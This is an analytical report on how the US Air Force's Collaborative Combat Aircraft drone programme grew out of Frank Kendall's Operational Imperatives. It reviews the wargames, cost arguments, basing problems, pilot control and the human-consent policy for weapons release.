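# How the US Collaborative Combat Aircraft grew out of Frank Kendall's Operational Imperatives

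## The seven Operational Imperatives and how they led to a drone programme

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed, semi-autonomous combat jet that works with piloted aircraft. The US Air Force uses the same name for the programme that buys these jets. A pilot in a fighter gives the CCA a task, such as holding formation, orbiting a point or attacking a target, and onboard software works out how to do it.

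The programme took shape under Frank Kendall, who became Secretary of the Air Force, the civilian head of both the Air Force and the Space Force, on 28 July 2021. He had previously run the Pentagon's buying system as undersecretary of defense for acquisition, technology and logistics. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF stands up Integrated Capabilities Office to advance Operational Imperatives*, he ordered a series of studies on his arrival to find where the two services fell short. The studies identified seven problems, which he called the Operational Imperatives. A team took on each one to work out what the department should buy. The CCA came out of the imperative on Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD), the effort to replace the F-22 fighter.

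### The seven problems

The list was still growing when Kendall began to talk about it. Federal News Network's *Air Force to focus on set of issues* reported in December 2021 that he had added the seventh item, on the B-21 bomber, that same week. He gave the fullest account on 3 March 2022, in a keynote to the Air Force Association's Warfare Symposium in Orlando. In the transcript, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watch, Read* (2022), he takes the imperatives in this order:

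1. Space: deciding which space systems the US needs so that its own communications, navigation and missile warning survive an attack, and so that an enemy's targeting satellites do not work undisturbed.
2. Battle management: narrowing the Advanced Battle Management System, a plan to link sensors and commanders through modern networks and AI, to the parts with a measurable military benefit.
3. Moving targets: finding and tracking large numbers of ships, aircraft and mobile missile launchers almost at once, a job that fell to ageing and vulnerable radar planes.
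4. NGAD: defining the whole family of systems around the next piloted fighter, including uncrewed combat aircraft.
5. Basing: keeping forward air bases open under missile attack, or giving the enemy less to aim at.
6. The B-21: asking of the new stealth bomber what the fourth imperative asked of the fighter.
7. Readiness: checking that the department could mobilise, move and supply its forces while a major power attacked its networks and transport.

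Officials usually call the NGAD imperative number 4, which matches the speech. Maj Gen Scott Jobe, one of its two leaders, used that number with reporters in the U.S. Air Force's *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022). It is also fourth in Grayson's slides, *Mission Engineering and the DAF Operational Imperatives* (2022). But Pope's *Kendall details ‘Seven Operational Imperatives’ & how they forge the Future Force*, the Air Force's own written summary of the speech, puts NGAD third and moving targets fourth, though the difference has no substantive effect.

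### Why piloted fighters were not enough

Kendall based his case on the threat from China and on cost. He said in the March speech that China had begun working on ways to defeat US power projection (the ability to send forces across an ocean and fight there) about 30 years earlier, after the First Gulf War. To show how much can change in 30 years, he described military advances in 30-year steps, starting in 1901. The United States had no military air arm that year, but by 1931 it had an Army Air Corps of about 1,700 aircraft. By 1961 it had jets, air-to-air missiles, satellites and nuclear weapons, and by 1991 it had used a stealth fighter in combat. For 1991 to 2021, he listed only Chinese advances: satellites that guide long-range missiles, weapons against other countries' satellites, accurate medium-range ballistic missiles, hypersonic weapons and a military service devoted to rockets.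 He said the United States had also improved, but too slowly.

Kendall set the teams two test cases, an invasion of Taiwan and a land assault on a NATO member. Russia had invaded Ukraine only days before, which made the second seem less hypothetical. Both cases put large forces on each side into a short, intense fight. He compared them to D-Day, with the outcome settled in hours, and contrasted them with the Eighth Air Force's long bombing campaign. Such cases favour larger fleets, because a small fleet of excellent fighters can run out of missiles while targets remain, and a fight that short leaves no time to build replacements.

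The Air Force could not afford enough fighters. "On its current trajectory the tactical air force is not affordable," Kendall said. The three piloted fighters it planned to buy were the F-35, the F-15EX and the NGAD fighter. All of them, even the F-35, which had in effect become the low-cost option, were too expensive to buy in the numbers needed as older aircraft retired.

Later figures support his account of the scale of the problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operational Imperative No. 4* (2023) reported that the Air Force needed 72 new fighters a year to keep the fleet under 28 years of age, a rate it had fallen far short of since the 1990s. The service's fiscal 2024 request did reach 72, with 48 F-35As and 24 F-15EXs. The NGAD fighter would make the problem worse, since Kendall expected each one to cost "hundreds of millions" of dollars and spoke of a fleet of about 200.

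Kendall's solution was to treat NGAD as a group of aircraft working together. One piloted jet, mainly the NGAD fighter but potentially an F-35, would control one to five uncrewed aircraft carrying different mixes of sensors and weapons. The pilot would direct them by "calling plays", like a quarterback. The uncrewed aircraft would also be attritable, meaning reusable but cheap enough that a commander could accept losing some. Kendall pointed out that a commander could even deliberately sacrifice one for a large enough advantage, which nobody would do with a piloted aircraft.

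In March 2022 Kendall spoke of drones costing roughly half as much as the piloted aircraft. That was still a great deal of money for a drone paired with an NGAD fighter, and even more for one paired with a B-21. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force B-21 and NGAD Programs Spawn Autonomous Shadow Aircraft* reported prices of up to $320 million each, and costs ten times those of the low-cost drones that companies had shown so far. By July 2023 the target for the fighter's companion had become less than half the cost of an F-35, a much lower limit.

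The affordability argument is also incomplete, because it shows that piloted fighters alone cannot fill the force but not that a drone at half the price does half a fighter's work. If the drone does less, the savings are not real. For evidence that it could do enough, Kendall relied on a study he had commissioned in his earlier post from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and on whatever the new teams would find.

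### From announcement to budget request

Kendall announced the drones before the teams had done most of their work. The War Zone's *Two New Secret Drone Programs Could Emerge* reports that in early December 2021 he told Politico he wanted two uncrewed combat aircraft in the fiscal 2023 budget. A few days later, on 9 December, he said that one would fly with fighters and the other with the B-21. Both would be "acknowledged classified" programmes, meaning that their funding totals would be public but their details secret. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kendall's Top Seven Priorities to Cope With Peer Adversaries*, he stressed that the Air Force would develop and produce these weapons, calling this "a commitment to go forward."

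The Air Force had committed to a drone programme but had yet to decide what kind of drone it wanted, or how to balance cost, disposability and capability. Breaking Defense's *Here's what we know about the classified drones the Air Force wants* cites an Air Force source who said the drone might be a decoy that tempts an enemy to reveal itself, a carrier for sensors, a "missile truck" that fires at targets found by fighters, or a sophisticated small fighter. The service might also buy several kinds.

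Each imperative had a team led by both people who fight with the equipment and people who develop and buy it. For NGAD the leaders were Jobe, who directed plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, and Brig Gen Dale White, who ran the Air Force's programmes for fighters and advanced aircraft. Operators usually write a requirement and then hand it to the developers and buyers, but here the two groups worked on it together. White said he had operators sitting in his acquisition division and "influencing outcomes in real time".

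Above the teams, Lt Gen Clinton Hinote led the operational side for the Air Force and Lt Gen Liquori for the Space Force, while Darlene Costello led acquisition and technology. Hinote was a natural choice because, as deputy chief of staff for strategy, integration and requirements, he was already responsible for developing Air Force strategy and validating what the service said it needed. McCullough, Naegele and Tirpak noted that people sometimes called him "the Air Force futurist".

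Because the seven problems overlapped, Kendall also wanted one person to coordinate the work. He recruited Tim Grayson, who had run DARPA's Strategic Technology Office for nearly four years and joined the department in January 2022. Kendall later described him as the "integrator" of the imperatives (ExecutiveBiz, 2022).

The department's Studies and Analysis organisation, under Rowayne Schatz, and the Space Warfare Analysis Center, under Andrew Cox, did the analysis. In December 2021 Kendall had moved his analysis office from the Air Staff to his own Secretariat so that it would support both services. The move also brought the analysts closer to Kendall, who had already announced the drones.

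Jobe said the NGAD team began with the Chinese air force's new fighters, sensors and missiles and asked what the United States would need to win. The team drew up the basic attributes of an uncrewed aircraft, including range, speed, endurance, communications and weapons, and tested them in simulations, some with fighter pilots at the controls. The values for those attributes are classified. Meanwhile, well before any formal competition, White's office asked companies how they understood the idea and what they could build. It also looked at how fast industry could build the aircraft, since affordable mass depends on production rates as much as on price.

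Jobe said the team "came across" the CCA during this assessment, but Kendall had described a piloted fighter directing up to five drones in December 2021, when the team was only getting started. More likely, the team tested and specified an idea that its sponsor already favoured. The analysis could still be right, and Jobe said he had started out "a little bit skeptical" and changed his mind. But the officers who vouched for the results were also preparing the programme, and the public could not see the results.

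The last step was funding, which Kendall had aimed to secure in fiscal 2023, starting in October 2022. In mid-November 2022, his officers were still preparing a programme of record (a programme with its own approved plan and place in the budget) and would not discuss timelines before the fiscal 2024 budget request. Brig Gen Joseph Kunkel, who was responsible for funding the imperatives, promised reporters "a significant investment".

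The fiscal 2024 request created the CCA programme. The Air Force asked for $392 million for CCAs and planned to spend $5.8 billion over five years. It put the money in the NGAD account, for which it sought $2.33 billion in all. Annual CCA spending would climb to $3 billion in fiscal 2028, the final year, which was more than half of the five-year total. The first request was enough to start development, but buying large numbers depended on budgets that later officials and Congresses would have to approve.

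### What the forerunners had shown

In March 2022 Kendall named three earlier efforts as the base for the new aircraft: Skyborg, a DARPA programme on air combat and Australia's Loyal Wingman. He said these and other efforts had "done enough to build confidence that this goal is achievable."

Skyborg mattered most. The Air Force Research Laboratory set it up to build an "autonomy core system", software that could fly many kinds of drone. The Air Force hired Boeing, General Atomics and Kratos to build aircraft for it. By November 2022 the software had flown on four types, including General Atomics' MQ-20 and Kratos' UTAP-22, and White said that the CCA programme would take it over directly and build on it. The flights were good evidence that the Air Force could develop the software separately from the airframe, and so replace either without starting again. They were much weaker evidence that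 the software could fight, since flying a drone safely is far easier than fighting with one.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme dealt with fighting. In its best-known result by then, a software agent beat an F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights in August 2020. A simulator gives software cleaner information than real sensors do, and close-range dogfighting is only a small part of what a CCA would have to do. The Air Force was also flying VISTA, an F-16 that carries autonomy software along with a human pilot. Jobe valued VISTA because it was already cleared to fly and carry weapons, which let testers find out how far they could trust the software before they removed the pilot.

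The Australian aircraft, built by Boeing and later named the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, had been flying since early 2021. Jobe's officers mostly wanted to learn from the Australians how to plan a mission, how to organise a unit and how many maintainers of each grade it needs. A service that means to operate such aircraft every day has to answer these questions. The Air Force also continued its own tests, flying Kratos' XQ-58 Valkyrie from Eglin in Florida, mainly to develop autonomy.

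In late 2022 the officers' claims were modest. "We did not swing for the fences," Jobe said. "We went for a base hit." He thought automatic take-off and landing, route and fuel planning, orbiting and formation flying were all within reach. A person would approve any use of weapons. It was still undecided how a busy pilot should give commands, and work on that in the F-22 and F-35 would start only in 2023.

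The evidence for that narrow claim was reasonable, but the technology had looked promising before. The War Zone pointed out that Boeing's two X-45A drones had done well in extensive tests in the 2000s without leading to any sizeable operational force, and that in 2006 the Pentagon ended the joint programme that was to follow them. This suggests that what had been missing was a decision to buy. Kendall agreed, and when asked what was new, he said the Air Force "hadn't committed" to such a programme before.

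### What the drones could not do alone

Kendall warned in the same speech that the NGAD aircraft "won't be viable without resilient forward basing". The Air Force relied on a handful of bases in the western Pacific and Europe, all at fixed, well-known locations, and China had a large stock of precise missiles to hit them. A cratered runway would ground uncrewed fighters as well as piloted ones. Buying more aircraft may add to the problem, because each needs a parking space, fuel and crews to load it.

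The Air Force's answer was Agile Combat Employment, which spreads aircraft from a main hub to smaller satellite bases so that an enemy has more places to attack. Kendall called this a step in the right direction but wanted it better defined and properly funded. The basing team had to find the right mix of dispersal, hardened shelters, deception and active defences. Most of these measures would be on the territory of allies, who would have to agree to them.

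The drones also depended on the other teams' work. A missile truck needs targeting data, which the moving-target imperative covered, and networks to carry that data, which the battle-management team was trying to define. If Chinese satellites could track US forces freely, neither the bases nor the aircraft would survive long. *Air and Space Force Perspective on CJADC2* (Grayson, 2023) lists four supporting topics that the department had added by July 2023: electronic warfare, air transport, munitions, and testing and training. At least two of these directly affect the CCA, which needs missiles to carry and ranges to practise on.

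A CCA programme could meet all its targets and still add little in a war over Taiwan if the basing work fell behind. The budget did not tie the two together, so Congress could fund the aircraft and neglect the shelters.

### The imperatives after Kendall

At first the imperatives were mainly a way to decide what to change in the fiscal 2023 budget. By July 2023 they had become "the central organizing principle" for investment in both services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Update on the Operational Imperatives*. But the teams were still mostly ad hoc, so they could move fast but had no permanent staff or place in the hierarchy.

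Kendall tried to fix this as part of a wider set of 24 organisational changes announced in February 2024. On 19 July 2024 he set up the Integrated Capabilities Office in the Secretariat, led by Grayson, to carry on the imperatives' work. It would advise the Secretary on modernisation across both services and bring together new teams of operators and acquisition staff. Many of the existing imperatives would "graduate", with established programmes taking over their work. A separate Integrated Capabilities Command was to take over writing the Air Force's requirements from the fighter, bomber and transport commands, which each wrote their own.

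Kendall left office in January 2025 with the change of administration. In February the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, paused the reorganisation, as Defense One (2025) reports. Kendall's successor, Troy Meink, dropped the new command that October after the existing commands strongly opposed it. In December he and the chief of staff, Gen Kenneth Wilsbach, decided what to do with the rest. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's 'Re-Optimization'*, they ended ten of the 19 changes that affected the Air Force or the department as a whole, kept eight and did not mention one.

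The U.S. Air Force's *Update on recent DAF efforts* lists the Integrated Capabilities Office as continuing and adds that it will take in the department's chief scientist. The command's functions moved into Air Force headquarters on 1 April 2026. The Secretary therefore kept his source of independent advice on modernisation, but the attempt to take requirements away from the operating commands failed.

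The CCA no longer depended on any of this, since it had its own programme office and budget. In September 2026, Edwards (2026) reported in *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design* that Meink was continuing the shift towards a mix of piloted and uncrewed aircraft, including CCAs. Two months later the Air Force adopted a new plan, Force Design 2026, which Fletcher (2026) describes in *US Air Force adopts new Force Design focusing on sensors and autonomy* as a turn towards artificial intelligence, autonomy and integrated sensors.

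## The wargames and studies behind the case for uncrewed aircraft

Kendall committed the Air Force to uncrewed combat aircraft in December 2021, so only earlier wargames and studies could have led him to that decision. Those from 2022 could still influence which drones the Air Force wanted and how much money it requested. Those done after the fiscal 2024 budget request could only test the decision or shape later purchases.

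### What Kendall had to go on in 2021

The oldest evidence is the DARPA study that Kendall commissioned around 2015. DARPA concluded that air combat needed a system-of-systems, meaning a set of aircraft, sensors and weapons that work together. The Air Force's Air Superiority 2030 plan of 2016 similarly held that no single new aircraft would be enough and called for a family of capabilities.

The drone wingman was also an older idea. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces it to the "Third Offset". Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, coined that term in 2014 for using better technology to counter the larger forces Russia and China could gather.

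The DARPA study came early enough to matter, but its conclusion that aircraft fight better as a group did not settle whether some of them should be uncrewed, or whether the uncrewed ones should be cheap.

The Air Force's own wargames addressed the question more directly. Between 2018 and 2020, the service ran three classified wargames, exercises in which teams play opposing sides and umpires judge the outcomes. Lt Gen Clinton Hinote, who later led the operational side of the imperatives, described them to Defense News in March 2021.

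In 2018 the players fought over the South China Sea with a force much like the one the Air Force had at the time. The scenario was easier than an invasion of Taiwan, but they still lost in record time. In 2019 they had to defend Taiwan and tried two kinds of force, one that operated inside the contested zone and one that attacked from a distance. They lost again, but officials thought the mix was getting closer to right and used what they had learned to choose the force for the 2020 game.

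The 2020 game lasted two weeks and was again about Taiwan. After seeing the American positions, the officer playing the Chinese commander at first declined to invade because an attack would not be rational. The game went ahead anyway, and the US side confined the Chinese forces to a single area and prevented a complete takeover, with heavy losses on all sides. Hinote would not give figures, but he put the Air Force's losses an "order of magnitude" below those of 2018, or roughly a tenth as high.

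Drones did four jobs in that game:

- Wingmen flew beside piloted fighters in contested airspace, adding missiles and sensor data. Hinote named Australia's Loyal Wingman as the capability the game tried to copy.
- Small, cheap drones formed a mesh network over the Taiwan Strait. Most of them only watched, but some could hit small ships. They could take off from Taiwan itself and so needed little range, and Hinote thought the Air Force could buy hundreds.
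- Attritable aircraft like the XQ-58 Valkyrie flew from Guam and attacked ships, aircraft and targets on the ground.
- A successor to the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, stayed farther back and relayed communications, sometimes with a radar for tracking aircraft.

This is the best public evidence from before the decision that a force with drones could hold off China, but it is much weaker evidence that the drones were the reason. The same force had a new long-range stealth fighter, a version of the F-35 still in development, and cargo planes that dropped pallets of guided missiles. Working networks linked the sensors and weapons of all the services. The Air Force had prepared remote airfields and never filled any of them more than halfway, and command teams of five to 30 people could direct the fight from tablets. Taiwan had also raised its defence spending. Any of these could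 have reduced the losses, and Hinote did not describe a second run without the drones.

The comparison with 2018 is even less exact, because both the scenario and the force changed. But the 2018 scenario was easier, so the improvement was probably real, whatever caused it.

Only the wingmen closely resemble the CCA that the Air Force went on to develop. The mesh over the strait used a different, far cheaper kind of drone. If the mesh accounted for much of the 2020 result, that result supports a different programme from the one Kendall started.

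Wargame results also depend on the umpires' rules for how often a drone finds its target or survives a missile, and for an aircraft that nobody has built, those rules are guesses. If a guess is too generous, the drone does well and nothing in the game exposes the error. Large games are also expensive to repeat, so one unusually good or bad commander can decide the result. Wargames are better at exposing bad plans and turning up new ones than at showing that a plan will work, so the 2018 defeat, with aircraft whose performance the Air Force knew well, probably deserves more trust than the 2020 success, with aircraft that did not exist.

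The Air Force also planned to take the results to Congress to win support for retiring old aircraft, and it had invited staff from the defence committees to help shape and interpret the 2020 game.

In September 2021 Gen Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, said "extensive analysis unambiguously shows" that the current fighter fleet would not succeed against China in the Taiwan Strait. CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* attributes some of that analysis to the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, an airpower think tank. Kelly's statement, like the 2018 game, was about the existing fleet, so it gave Kendall a strong reason for change but did not show that drones were the right change.

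### The classified analysis of 2022

The imperative team under Jobe and White did its work in time to influence the design and the budget. Jobe told reporters in November 2022 that "multiple independent studies" had shown that CCAs made the Air Force more effective in combat. He did not name the studies.

Studies by different groups can agree because they all took the drone's range, stealth and missile performance from the same official estimates. In that case the studies aren't independent, and five of them provide little more evidence than one. Only people with security clearances can check whether this happened.

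According to the U.S. Air Force transcript, Jobe said that F-22 and F-35 pilots controlled simulated CCAs in the simulator trials, as did battle managers from the E-7, a radar plane that directs other aircraft. They ran air-to-air intercepts and fired missiles. Such trials are a good test of whether a busy pilot can make use of a drone. They are weaker evidence of whether the drone would survive, because that depends on how the programmers modelled the enemy. Companies in the industry, which stood to gain from a programme, also supported the trials.

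The department's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, also studied CCAs. The study's public abstract, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Next Generation Air Dominance* (U.S. Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, 2023), lists the panel's tasks but gives no findings. The panel looked at how CCAs might fight, which technologies they needed and how risky those were. It also looked at how to divide the work between the pilot and artificial intelligence, how to test the aircraft, and what to invest in. It started from the imperative team's own products and asked how CCAs would work with piloted aircraft, so even a favourable report would have been mostly advice on carrying out the plan and only a limited check on whether the plan was right.

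### The Mitchell Institute's games

Most of the detailed public evidence came later, from three exercises that the Mitchell Institute held between 2023 and 2025. The institute describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, and says it does not advocate for particular companies or systems. Its parent body, the Air & Space Forces Association, describes itself in *How Big Should the Air Force Be?* (2026) as "dedicated to advocating" for the Air Force and Space Force. Defence industry staff played in all three exercises, and Anduril and General Atomics, which build the first CCAs, supplied graphics for the cover of one of the reports. The hosts and many of the players had reasons to welcome the conclusion that the Air Force needs more aircraft, though this does not make the results wrong.

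*The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) describes the July 2023 wargame. Three teams from the Air Force and industry had to win control of the air in a 2030 war over Taiwan. They could choose from ten hypothetical drones in three price bands. Expendable drones cost $2 million to $15 million, recoverable ones $15 million to $40 million, and the two most fighter-like designs more than $40 million.

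All three teams sent drones in first. One planned an opening wave of 110 small drones, each with two air-to-air missiles, and 30 drones for jamming and relaying data. B-52 bombers and F-15EX fighters would launch half of the armed drones from outside the range of Chinese defences, and the rest would take off from the ground. The team expected to lose the small drones. They would hunt the KJ-500, the radar plane that guides China's long-range shots, and make Chinese defences reveal themselves and waste missiles. F-22s and F-35s would follow, each with two stealthy drones carrying six missiles apiece. Another team, which had to protect American tankers and radar planes, asked for roughly three drones for every piloted fighter.

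Kendall had described a pilot who stayed in charge and directed the drones. The Mitchell players wanted to use drones more boldly, with some fighting ahead of the pilots and under less supervision. Gunzinger and colleagues acknowledge that this would require better software and sensors, which would raise the price.

The game showed what experienced planners do when they have drones, but it could not measure how much the drones helped, because no team had to plan without them. The Mitchell Institute (2024) published sample questions from the game about what other features the teams wanted in a CCA and where they would base it.

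*Logistics While Under Attack* (Gunzinger, 2025) reports on the 2024 exercise, which was a harder test. Three teams chose from eleven designs, the cheapest being a missile carrier at $2 million to $6 million. They first planned a week of fighting as if supplies were unlimited. Logistics experts then worked out the fuel, weapons, people and transport the plans would need.

The teams had to change their plans. Together they had asked for 45 per cent more expendable drones than the institute's imagined 2030 stock contained, and they could have used up every air-to-air missile in the theatre in less than a week. Flying in replacements by C-130 looked too dangerous, so the teams proposed storing drones near Taiwan before the war. They also swapped some missile carriers for drones that jam radars or imitate fighters. One team devised a small loitering weapon costing about $50,000 and asked for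 2,000 of them.

The missile shortage complicates the case for affordable mass. Missile trucks let a force carry more missiles, but if the supply of missiles is the limit, adding trucks makes them run out sooner. Gunzinger still recommended buying expendable CCAs in the "high hundreds to low thousands".

In June 2025 the institute compared two forces in a wargame set in 2035, with China landing troops on Taiwan (Gunzinger and Penney, *Rebuilding American Airpower*, 2026). Team Doolittle had a partly modernised version of today's Air Force, and Team Mitchell had the force that a larger budget might buy. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), the main differences were that Doolittle had 28 B-21 bombers and none of the new piloted F-47 fighters, while Mitchell had 85 B-21s and 40 F-47s. Both teams had large numbers of CCAs, some reusable and some built for a single flight.

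Neither team had enough aircraft to attack continuously, so both struck in bursts and used CCAs to keep up the pressure in between. The institute's slides, *Rebuilding America’s Air Force* (Gunzinger and Penney, 2026), record that the Doolittle team failed to stop the landing and that the Mitchell team "may have succeeded but by the thinnest of margins". Neither team could have sustained a long war.

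This comparison does not isolate the effect of the drones either. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*, Team Mitchell also had more CCAs and more radar planes, so four things changed at once. But Doolittle had plenty of CCAs and still lost, so if the umpires were about right, drones cannot make up for a shortage of long-range stealth aircraft. However, the institute excluded the Navy, the other US services and all allied forces, partly to save time, and this must have made the Air Force's shortages look worse.

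Gunzinger also said the teams would have lost more aircraft on the ground to missile attacks than in air combat. This fits Kendall's early warning about forward bases. The players moved many aircraft farther back to reduce these losses, but the longer distances meant they could fly fewer sorties (single flights by single aircraft).

In all three exercises, the players concluded that CCAs add to the piloted fleet and do not reduce the number of advanced fighters the Air Force needs. Gunzinger and Penney recommend at least 300 F-47s and 200 B-21s as well as a substantial CCA force. Kendall, by contrast, had started from the problem of a fighter fleet that the Air Force could not afford. If the players are right, CCAs may still be the cheapest way to get more missiles into the air, but they raise the total cost.

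The institute held another game in June 2026 and planned a report on it. The game had 80 participants and covered possible simultaneous wars in Europe and the Pacific.

### CSBA on bases, sorties and losses

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), another Washington think tank, takes money from foundations, government agencies and companies. Its main study of the programme, *Ready Player None?* (Sharp, May 2025), draws on public documents, Air Force briefings, a survey of 38 experts and confidential exchanges with more than 30 people in industry. Sharp thought the programme could succeed, and rated it well on defining the problem and finding money. He rated it worst on basing and supply, where the experts he consulted had not seen a convincing plan.

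Sharp also reports complaints, from inside and outside the Air Force, that some of the official CCA analysis had not met expectations. These complaints matter because the Air Force relied heavily on analysis to justify the aircraft, but his note cites only one industry expert to support them.

His historical example suggests that drones that need no runway, which players in the Mitchell games liked, may still need a lot of equipment and people. In the Vietnam War the Air Force flew the AQM-34 Lightning Bug, a reconnaissance drone that came down by parachute. Too many broke on landing, so helicopters began catching them in mid-air. This worked 96.7 per cent of the time, but by one estimate it accounted for half the drone's operating cost. By another estimate, moving 36 Lightning Bugs took nearly as much airlift as moving 72 F-4 fighters.

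For the Taiwan case Sharp built a simple model, which he set out in a companion report. Sharp (2025), in *No Dominant Strategy for Air Dominance*, assumes 500 CCAs at bases in Japan and the Philippines, each with a combat radius of 750 nautical miles. The number of sorties each aircraft flies in a day is:

24 ÷ (transit + loiter + turnaround + maintenance), with all times in hours

Transit is the flight out and back at 500 knots, and turnaround is always two hours. Maintenance takes one hour at a main US base or two elsewhere, plus 0.68 hours per flight hour. Aircraft based closer to Taiwan can loiter longer, so the flight-hour part of maintenance also limits their sortie rate. Sharp uses it as a rough stand-in for the danger of operating near China.

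He compared two kinds of mission, with no more than 36 aircraft at a base. CCAs that fired and went straight home could launch over 2,000 missiles in the first day, at two per sortie, compared with fewer than 1,500 if they stayed near Taiwan to watch or jam. The shorter missions would burn up to 4.1 million pounds of fuel a day, nearly 100 C-130 loads, while the longer ones would burn about 2.9 million.

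These figures also give a rough idea of how many CCAs could be in the air at once. At Sharp's figure of 4,000 pounds of fuel per sortie, the fleet would fly about 725 long missions a day. From a base 650 nautical miles away, in the middle of the range of distances he found best, his equations give 2.6 hours of transit and 4.9 hours of loitering. Around 225 aircraft would then be airborne at any moment, about 150 of them on station near Taiwan. With quick missions, around 110 would be airborne, nearly all of them in transit. Both estimates are for the opening day, before any losses. Nearly five hours of loitering also seems generous for an aircraft with that combat radius.

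Losses would shrink the fleet quickly. Sharp modelled quick missions near Taiwan using two loss rates from American bombers over Europe in the Second World War. If 8 per cent of sorties ended in a loss, as in early 1943, the whole fleet would be gone in 23 days. At 4 per cent, the rate of early 1944, 41 aircraft would remain after 30 days. To keep at least 200 in combat for a month, the Air Force would need nearly 800 in reserve, or 1,300 in the theatre and almost 2,000 worldwide. Sharp therefore thought the Air Force's early goal of at least 1,000 CCAs was "entirely reasonable".

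At $10 million each, the 1,300 aircraft would cost $13 billion. The same money would buy 200 at $65 million each, which would be enough only if almost none were lost. Sharp's model cannot show which fleet would fight better, because it leaves out combat between the two sides, teamwork with piloted aircraft and aerial refuelling.

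## Why drones were kept for fighters and dropped for the B-21

The Air Force intends CCAs to fight under a pilot's direction, although Sharp's model treats them as a separate fleet. In December 2021 Kendall wanted pilot-directed drones for both the next fighter and the B-21 bomber. By July 2022 he wanted them only for the fighter, because a drone with the B-21's range would have saved too little money.

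### How a pilot directs a CCA

Kendall's plan had one pilot directing one to five drones by picking from "plays" that the Air Force had prepared in advance.

In the November 2022 briefing, transcribed by the U.S. Air Force, Maj Gen Jobe described a pilot who takes off in an F-35, takes "custody" of a CCA, meaning control of its functions, and tells it to fly in formation. A short command is enough because the spacing and other limits are already in the software. One controller should be able to pass custody to another, which matters in combat because a drone needs a new controller if its current one is shot down. The Navy had talked of handing its own drones to an Air Force controller. Jobe thought this would work once both services used the same message formats and data standards, which they did not yet do.

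Jobe doubted that pilots would command the drones through the fighter's throttle and stick, and suggested a tablet. The Air Force later planned to put tablet controls in the F-22, according to TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. The F-22 is the "threshold platform", the first aircraft that CCAs must work with. AIAA's *USAF Considering Expanding CCA Pairing Capabilities Beyond F-22* (2025) lists the F-16, F-35A, F-15E and F-15EX as possible later partners.

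In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a CCA in flight for the first time. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the pilot gave high-level orders to a single YFQ-44A, Anduril's CCA. The drone's software then carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The flight is good evidence that the basic method works, but little evidence that a pilot under attack can manage five drones at once.

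The radio link between a CCA and its piloted aircraft is a weak point. In 2024 Kendall said that armed CCAs "must be under tight control", which meant staying in line-of-sight contact with the piloted aircraft. A CCA that loses contact has to return to base. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why the Air Force Paused NGAD* (2024) puts the possible distance between the two aircraft at nearly 200 miles for a CCA at 25,000 feet. Jamming would probably shorten that distance, and an enemy who broke the link could remove a drone from the fight without firing at it.

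### Who decides to fire

In 2022 the officers promised that a person would approve any use of weapons. Jobe said there would be a human "in or on the loop". A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while one on the loop supervises and can step in. Brig Gen Kunkel said more exactly that a person would consent "to weapons coming off an airplane". Jobe expected the pilot to mark a target on a screen or press a button. He also thought some non-kinetic effects, such as jamming, might need the same care, since they could do as much harm if they went wrong.

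The Air Force still rules out CCAs using weapons autonomously and reserves every release decision for a human operator. It repeated this in July 2026 in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, which announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target. But in the same statement Gen Dale White, who had helped lead the NGAD team, said that a CCA could run the firing sequence itself "within pilot-defined parameters".

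The two statements are compatible if the pilot approves a particular target and the software then handles the aiming and timing. But the public wording could also mean that the pilot can approve every aircraft in a certain area, in which case consent would mean much less.

Kendall thought the pressure to loosen control would grow. In CSIS's *A Conversation with Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall* (2025), he recalled serving with a Hawk air-defence missile battery in Europe in 1975. His console had a switch marked "automatic" that would have let the system shoot down aircraft on its own, but his unit never used it. He expected future battles to move at machine speed, with people overseeing the decisions, and called the right balance "a tough problem to resolve". The requirement for human consent is therefore a policy that a later government could change without building a new aircraft.

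### The half-cost and equal-range conditions

The sixth imperative covered the family of systems around the B-21, and a drone was only one possible member. Kendall wanted one because the B-21 could get through enemy defences but was very expensive and could carry a limited load. A cheaper drone might add weapons or sensors to each mission.

Kendall set two conditions in his March 2022 speech, transcribed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Keynote, Kendall Warns ‘Putin Made a Very Serious Miscalculation’* (2022). A drone should cost about half as much as the piloted aircraft it accompanied, and it had to fly as far as that aircraft and still carry "a reasonable payload when it gets there".

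Kendall spoke of drones that cost "at least half as much" as the piloted aircraft, which Aviation Week took to mean no less than half. But he later described one-half as the minimum the Air Force should try to achieve and added, "I'd love it to be lower." He most likely meant that the drones should cost no more than half as much as the piloted aircraft.

Even so, the limit was very high. Aviation Week estimated the B-21's target price at about $640 million after inflation, so a half-price drone would cost $320 million, as much as four F-35As. It used the Congressional Budget Office's 2018 forecast of $300 million for the NGAD fighter, so a half-price drone would cost $150 million. The Air Force Research Laboratory had used "attritable" for drones costing $2 million to $20 million. The bomber's drone would cost 16 times the top of that range, and the fighter's 7.5 times.

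Drones at half the price of the crewed aircraft would not have produced affordable mass for the fighter either. One $300 million fighter with five $150 million drones costs $1.05 billion, as much as three and a half fighters. With five $20 million drones, the same formation costs $400 million. The fighter plan made financial sense only if its drones cost far less than Kendall's limit, as they did under the Air Force's later price targets.

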